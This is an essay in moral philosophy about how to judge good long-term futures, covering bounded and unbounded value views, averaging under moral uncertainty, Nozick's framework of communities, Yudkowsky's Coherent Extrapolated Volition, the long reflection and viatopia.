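The moral view most satisfied with common-sense utopia may, oddly, also favor extinction if it sets no lower limit on how bad a future can be. Suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Then a chance of just over 1 in 10,000 of the worst future outweighs a near certainty of the best, so extinction would be better than taking that risk.

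Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible class. They have shown that the class is narrow, but it is harder to show by their method that it is implausible, because the fussy alternatives have consequences that are just as hard to accept. On a linear view, a gamble with a 99.999 percent chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia. On a view that counts bads separately, one unhappy solar system can cancel half the value of 10²² happy ones. Someone who has to accept one strange result could reasonably choose the view that fits her judgment about common-sense utopia.

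In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse describes another way to be easygoing. A person might want only that her own part of the universe goes as she wishes and that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. If others would give up little by granting what she wants, she may be able to get it by trade. He thinks the arguments make such positions harder to hold than they look, but not hopeless. People who adopt the three-part formula may often think similarly, wanting love and fun for those they can imagine and mostly wanting nothing horrible to happen in distant galaxies.

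### When we don't know which view is right

A person who is unsure whether value has a limit could average several views, as in the earlier comparison of theories of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three kinds of utilitarianism, each with a probability of one third:

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
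| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. By this calculation, it barely counts as mostly great. A 54 percent chance of the best feasible future would be slightly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

The result depends on giving every view the same distance in value between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this choice is arbitrary, and they have a good argument against it. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If we keep the distance the same anyway, then on that view alone, a choice whose stakes on Earth haven't changed counts for less than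 a billionth of what it did. The unbounded view would have become almost irrelevant to such choices because astronomers found that there was more to gain.

They suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst feasible future should have the same score on both. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so the best feasible future can keep the same score on both. Meeting both conditions requires multiplying the unbounded view's scores by 10,000. Common-sense utopia then scores 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, while the best feasible future scores 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each bounded view. Averaged across the three views, common-sense utopia is worth only about 0.0003 times as much as the best feasible future.

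Nothing about common-sense utopia or the three moral views has changed between 0.53 and 0.0003. Only the exchange rate has. The difference could also reverse a practical decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If eutopia and dystopia have the scores of the best and worst feasible futures, the safety-focused option averages about 0.53 under the original method and the upside-focused option about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Under the pairwise method, the averages are about 168 and 1,667, so the upside-focused option is roughly ten times better. Under another method, which adjusts the views so that each has the same typical spread between better and worse outcomes, the two options are nearly equal,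 with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which option is best, but they think the fairest methods give more weight to unbounded views and are therefore fussy. They also mention a way to resist this. The stakes on an unbounded view might be highest in some much larger universe, where people could create far more value than in ours. Someone who doesn't yet know which universe she is in could plan to follow the unbounded view if she is in the larger one and the bounded views if she is in ours. Nobody has settled how to make these comparisons, so any single number for how far common-sense utopia falls short is much less certain than it looks.

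### Wonderful anyway

Even if common-sense utopia is worth only a ten-thousandth of the best feasible future, it would still be a marvellous place to live. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that measuring futures as fractions of the best can fail to convey an appropriate mood. Even in a future at 0.00001, which sounds barren, the inhabitants' joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and the possibility of a better future would not diminish them. They could far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

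This corrects a misleading impression but doesn't refute the argument. The fraction of the best possible value that a future achieves matters when people are choosing between futures, since anyone who could have either common-sense utopia or ten thousand worlds like it has a reason to care about the difference. It matters much less for deciding whether a future is acceptable. Almost any future would score low on a fussy view, including nearly all the wonderful ones, so a low score doesn't show that the formula has wrongly accepted a bad future.

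A participant in the same thread questioned whether people should aim for the best at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small island. The participant preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea, in waters that are better in some places than others. If we will probably miss the island anyway, it may be wiser to improve the ship and keep moving towards better waters. He mentioned the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* discusses cases where steady improvement leads away from the ideal. In such cases, reaching the ideal may first require making things worse.

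Moorhouse agreed that the island is a poor image in some ways, since we can ask how life on the ship is going whether or not it arrives. He also said that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one, especially if it means gambling everything on a small chance of success. He hoped that aiming high and improving steadily would mostly involve the same actions. For example, preventing a small group from seizing all power is a good idea on either approach.

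The product model gives another reason to be modest about aiming for the best future. If the future's value depends on 100 independent factors like those in the toy model, perfecting one doubles the expected value but leaves it close to zero. With five factors, perfecting one raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16, and perfecting three raises it to 1/4. So aiming for a near-best future makes most sense if only a few things have to go right, or if one improvement, such as better moral reasoning, would raise many factors at once.

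But a narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet engineers build many aeroplanes because they know what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is about what happens if nobody seriously tries to find out what is best and bring it about, but people who did try might succeed.

### The formula as a floor and as a target

These arguments make the three-part formula seem better suited to being a minimum requirement than a target, since a future could meet it and still not be good enough. If some factors in a good future multiply, the most useful clauses name factors whose absence would ruin everything else. Consciousness is the clearest example, followed closely by fun and care, since knowledge, art and freedom would be worth much less in a world where everyone was miserable or indifferent to everyone else.

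An agent that used the formula as a target would settle for the small planet, because it takes far less effort than common-sense utopia or 20 billion galaxies. Telling the agent to produce as many qualifying lives as possible would decide the population size without anybody having thought about it. If there are seven goods that the formula doesn't mention and the agent leaves their scores to chance, as in the toy model, a civilisation that scores 0.8 on each of consciousness, care and fun has an expected value of only 0.004.

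How urgent it is to improve on a qualifying future depends on how far it falls short of the best. MacAskill (2025) illustrates this in *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. But if a typical surviving future were worth 0.53, like common-sense utopia under the first averaging method, the ratio would be only about 3.5.

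These ratios compare complete solutions to both problems, and nobody has a complete solution to either. MacAskill thinks improving good futures is probably the less tractable of the two, which is why he isn't confident that it should come first. He also warns against committing to any particular vision today, because we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He aims instead for viatopia, a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

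The warning applies to the formula if people treat it as a description of the best future and make it permanent. A civilisation could meet all three criteria and then forbid any change that might put them at risk. It would then go on meeting the minimum for a billion years and never find out what else it could have had. If it treated the formula only as a minimum, its members could keep debating population size, digital minds and what to do with distant galaxies.

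## Specifying a process instead of an outcome

People who can't agree on a description of a good future might still agree on how to choose one, just as a family that can't agree on the perfect holiday can agree to take turns choosing. They wouldn't need to list every good thing in advance, because the people taking part could discover more along the way.

The political philosopher John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with gambling. A trial is a way of finding out whether somebody is guilty, and a jury can get this wrong even if everyone follows the rules. A fair lottery can't pick the wrong winner, because nobody had a claim to the prize before the draw. If choosing a future is like a trial, a good process is only evidence that the chosen future is good, but if it is like a lottery, the fairness of the process is what makes the future acceptable.

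### Communities that people can leave

Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a framework for many utopias. He thought people were too different for any one society to be best for everyone, and asked readers to imagine a single ideal community for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses.

Robert Nozick starts with a fantasy in which you can create any world you like, but its inhabitants can leave for worlds of their own. If you make yourself emperor and take everything, your subjects will leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Suppose nine people produce 90 units of whatever they value, and you would raise the total to 102 by joining them. If you demand 15, they are better off without you. If they offer you 5, a similar group can offer you 8 and still gain. Competition between groups pushes your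 share towards 12, the amount you add.

Real people can't create worlds, but they can found, join and leave communities. In Nozick's proposal, a central authority stops communities from attacking each other and protects everyone's right to leave. Members can live as strictly as they like within a community, so it could be monastic or communist. The result is whatever mixture of communities people choose to stay in. Nozick doubted that anybody knew enough to design the best society, and preferred to let people try many and abandon the failures.

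This works well as long as people leave places that are bad for them. But a community that handed out an addictive drug might keep more of its members than one that was better for them but demanded more effort. Nozick also recognised that moving is difficult, that some communities would try to keep members ignorant of the alternatives, and that somebody has to make sure children learn about them.

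### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

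The AI starts with models of the minds of everyone alive. It predicts what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would discard Fred's wish to kill, because the person he hopes to become would be horrified by it.

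The AI then looks for wishes that agree. A firm preference held by 10 percent of people may outweigh a muddled one held by 60 percent. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open. Yudkowsky also wanted warnings to count for more than positive instructions. If our distant, wiser selves valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, this might justify protecting the cheesecakes that exist, but not making everybody fill their lives with them. While writing, he changed his mind about whether to build this rule in from the start.

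The process produces its own successor, which could be another AI, a constitution or a short list of rules. If people would not want an AI to act on their volitions at all, the process shuts down.

The essay argues against using any short list of values as a target. Suppose human psychology has 245 separate drives, and somebody gives an AI perfect copies of ten. The AI could sacrifice the other 235 whenever they got in the way. With a three-item list, it could sacrifice 242. Extrapolating from whole minds is supposed to include every drive, even those nobody has identified.

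Specifying a process is an extremely difficult technical problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an advanced AI a complicated goal. According to the article, agreement is also likely to be limited, since nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips but still disagree about much else.

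### Time to think, and a place to think from

Human beings could also do the thinking themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), proposed a strategy in which humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflects for a long time on what to do, and finally sets about achieving its potential (quoted in *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). MacAskill, who has promoted the idea with Ord, describes this long reflection as a stable period in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

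Safety comes first because even small risks add up, so humanity's long-run survival requires the risk to keep falling. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe every year, humanity's chance of surviving for 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk is instead 1 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 percent.

A long reflection also requires people to put off steps they can't reverse, such as dividing up the galaxies. Somebody would have to restrain anyone who didn't want to wait, which could take a great deal of control. Superintelligent assistants might greatly shorten the wait, but people would then have to decide how far to trust arguments they couldn't follow.

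MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a viatopia, a stopping point from which society is on track for a near-best future. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he explains that the word means roughly "by way of this place". Lost hikers can similarly climb to higher ground to get a better view, even if they don't know where they should end up.

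MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Utopianism has a poor record, because each generation's ideal society tends to appal its descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once. People will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down and invest in wisdom and security, and a list of urgent problems doesn't settle which should come first.

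To describe a good stopping point, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, whose "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list of *societal* primary goods contains material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, for society to steer well, a wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Decision-making should help people to realise their values, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

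The five primary goods are all instrumental, so they have the weakness of other criteria based on means. A civilisation of unfeeling machines could have abundance, science, peace, trade and safety. Only the further conditions could rule out such a future, and only if "people" means beings with experiences. Lists of means are easier to agree on than lists of ends, partly because they leave out what the means are for.

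### Markets as a process

One commenter on the viatopia essay thought that markets might already be the best route. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm third parties, and let people trade. Nobody would have to define the best future, because it would emerge from what people bought and sold.

The commenter's argument relied on two theorems in welfare economics, and another commenter objected to that use of them. The first theorem says that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. This guarantee is weak, because if two people divide 100 units of wealth, a split of 99 to 1 meets the condition just as well as an even split. A world in which one person thrives and eight billion are miserable can meet it too. The second theorem says that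 markets can reach any such outcome, including the fairest, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. The fairness of the outcome may then depend mostly on the redistribution.

The first commenter accepted that redistribution was essential and made the more modest claim that markets, competition law, taxes and transfers might be enough, and were a better place to start than designing a system from scratch. This is sensible advice about institutions, but it doesn't ensure a good long-run future, because even well-regulated markets serve buyers in proportion to what they can spend. If unconscious machines come to own most of the wealth, markets will mostly supply what those machines are programmed to acquire, and little of what is produced will be for fun.

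The commenter also suggested encouraging many types of civilisation and arranging the competition so that those with the happiest members grow fastest. If someone could do this, it would solve Bostrom's problem of competition eliminating enjoyment, but they would need enough power to set the terms of competition between civilisations.

### Processes that end badly

All of these processes can lead to a future without joy or care. In the worst example, which Yudkowsky gives himself, only 20 percent of humanity turns out to care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent, who would lose nothing by it, might approve a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to block it in advance, because designers who adjust the process until it gives the answer they want are no longer consulting humanity.

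A criterion based on process can also reject good futures. Suppose a species drifts into a happy, affectionate way of life without anybody having debated it, extrapolated it or chosen it over the alternatives. Its members might be living well, but their future would fail a strict requirement that people choose their future well. However, a process criterion can distinguish between two galaxies that are identical now if only one of them began with a massacre, which no description of their present state can do.

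Describing a process doesn't avoid having to make value judgements either. Each proposal has to say, or leave somebody else to say, who takes part, what counts as progress and when to act:

| Proposal | Who takes part | What counts as progress | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | People able to join or leave communities | Moving somewhere one prefers | Never |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive at the start | Knowing more and becoming who one wishes to be | When coherent wishes produce a successor |
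| Long reflection | Humanity, once it is safe | Better arguments about the good life | When people have worked out what to aim for |
| Viatopia | Left open | Greater ability to steer well | Left open |

The choice of participants matters a great deal. Yudkowsky would start with human beings and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees depend on human goodwill. He also rejects giving everyone a separate extrapolation. A baby doesn't yet want to become an adult, so an AI that served only the baby's volition might turn it into a very clever infant. He prefers a collective process partly because its participants could later vote to give each person control of their own future, while people in separate processes could never vote to recombine. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but a collective process gives the majority the first vote.

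Deciding what counts as progress is no easier. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious. He can't explain its appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a field of happy puppies. It is hard to tell whether the all-knowing Carlsmith has discovered something wonderful or gone wrong. Asking which kind of reflection an ideal Carlsmith would endorse doesn't help, because there are many candidates for the ideal Carlsmith, and each may endorse the method that produced it.

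### Whether people would agree

These differences would matter less if every reasonable process led to the same outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, asks whether people would reach a near-best future if they tried, given how narrow the target is. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, even under fairly good conditions, most people with power probably wouldn't come to hold the right moral view and act on it.

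As with the theories of wellbeing, people today agree mostly about means, such as health and wealth. They also haven't reflected for very long, so small differences in their views could still grow, just as two hikers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Past moral progress is weak evidence of future agreement, because much of it happened when mistreated groups protested, which animals such as chickens can't do.

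The essay also considers whether moral facts exist independently of anybody's opinions. If they do, careful people may discover them, but the facts could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If they don't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same view. Even two convinced hedonists would need to settle which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

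Wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much one person can use, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion.

They are more hopeful about a scenario in which a minority converges on the right view and trades with everybody else. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a few total utilitarians want to fill the universe with happy minds. If the utilitarians get the other galaxies, both groups can have nearly everything they want. People could also agree on hybrid goods, such as lives that are both blissful and wise.

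Whether a hybrid is worthwhile depends on how well it scores by each group's standards. For example, two groups might each control half of the available galaxies and value them in proportion to their number. If each group uses its own half as it likes, each achieves 0.5 of the value it could have achieved with all the galaxies. Both gain by combining their resources if the result scores 0.8 by both standards, but they should stay apart if the best combination scores only 0.3. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that low scores are common among groups with unlimited ambitions, because each wants something very specific. Two groups that worship different gods, for example, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

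People who want some version of the three-part formula to come true nearby are in a good position to trade, because their hopes would take few resources to satisfy. The Forethought essay recommends setting aside a small share of cosmic resources for views like theirs, which could be enough for a near-best future by their standards.

Threats could prevent trade from leading to a good future. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can promise to torture animals unless he hands over his resources. Even if he complies and no animal suffers, he can no longer use those resources to do good. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the damage can be enormous. Suppose 1 percent of all resources go into such threats, and each unit used this way does as much harm as 100 other units do good. The total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill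 say they haven't studied threats deeply. They note that researchers publish little on the subject because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They think that if threats could be prevented, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on nearly all the moral views they consider, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans whatever a minority values most. The Forethought essay ends with guarded optimism. In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

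Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a pessimist about agreement should act as though it is possible and support a fair process instead of seizing power. If nobody's values ever converge, they suppose that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the future's value, by that person's standards, to about a millionth of what total control could achieve. If people's values do tend to converge, and a surviving future is worth 10 percent of the best, raising humanity's chance of survival by just 1 in 100,000 would also add a millionth. They think a dedicated person can raise it by more than that.

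People also have to be willing to start a process and then accept its result. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, treats these as separate problems. Most people don't want to maximise anything and are content once they have enough, so it should be easy to win support for a prosperous and free viatopia. Getting them to act on its eventual conclusions is harder. Arel answers that people's judgement would improve along the way, and he mentions replacing a single grand reflection with an ongoing one, in which a society thinks carefully before each major step. This reduces the danger of relying entirely on one conclusion, but doesn't guarantee that people will like the conclusions any better.

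### Using the formula to check the process

The formula and the process can correct each other. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted result before the AI acted on it and could only approve or reject it. The judge could not demand changes, because that would mean personally choosing the future.

He also saw why a judge might wrongly refuse. Most people from 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He thinks any good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. A judge who applied the three-part formula instead of personal taste would avoid many of these mistakes, because the formula doesn't mention marriage, property or religion.

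The invented example of 100 futures, in which the three-clause criterion passed 18 of 20 good futures and 6 of 80 bad ones, gives an idea of how much such a check could help. Suppose a process ends in a good future 80 percent of the time, and the criterion is just as accurate on its results. About 98 percent of the results that passed would then be good. But 26.5 percent of all results would fail, and about three in ten of those would have been good.

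If designers respond to a refusal by trying one process after another until they like the result, they are using the process as an excuse for their own choice. Yudkowsky would allow them three designs. Picking one of three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while picking one of sixteen would give them 4. The participants might also learn what the judge is looking for and aim to satisfy the wording, which would make the formula a target again.

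Alternatively, people could treat the formula as a first draft and let the process revise it. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever succeeded his process would include a bill of rights, but he refused to write one. He said that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each item has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, even a three-item list has only about a 34 percent chance of having no mistakes.

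But if people can use a process to revise everything, they can also vote to abolish the process itself. MacAskill's stability condition is meant to make that difficult, and the formula could have similar protection. Removing consciousness, care or fun might require a larger majority than passing an ordinary law, and a second vote several generations later to confirm the decision. This would delay good revisions as well as bad ones, but the delay seems minor if the future lasts for millions of years.

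### A population that gives up fun

Suppose ten billion people spend a thousand years deciding how their descendants should live. They are well informed, nobody threatens or deceives them, and they can try any way of life they are curious about. Then 95 percent vote to remove the capacity for enjoyment from all later generations, because they have come to believe that solemn understanding is the highest good and that pleasure interferes with it. Their descendants will be conscious, look after one another and feel no pain, but they will never enjoy anything.

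This future fails the three-part formula. Broadening "fun" to include a monk's peace doesn't help, because the descendants won't enjoy peace either. The future does pass if the only criterion is that a fair and informed population chose it.

Someone who thinks of the process as a trial, rather than a lottery whose result she has to accept, can treat the vote as evidence. Suppose she began with 5 percent confidence that such a future could be good, and believes the population would be ten times as likely to choose it if it were good as if it were bad. If they choose it, her confidence should rise to about 34 percent, or to about 84 percent if she believes they would be a hundred times as likely. She shouldn't count ten billion votes as ten billion separate pieces of evidence, since the voters spent a thousand years influencing one another and could all have made the same mistake.

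Even Yudkowsky wouldn't accept every outcome of his process. He writes that he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them. He would also have to take seriously his own warning that a good future will contain something horrifying.

A vote to give up enjoyment is flawed whatever one thinks of fun, because it mostly affects descendants who had no say and will never know what they are missing. The case for respecting the voters' choice would be much stronger if they gave up only their own enjoyment. They could also leave their descendants the ability to restore enjoyment and tell them what it was like, so that the choice could be reversed if it was a mistake.

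The 500 million people who voted against it don't have to go along with it. Under Nozick's framework, they can move to another planet and go on having fun there. They have no right to force that way of life on the majority, but they can keep in touch, so the majority's descendants will be able to see what their ancestors gave up.
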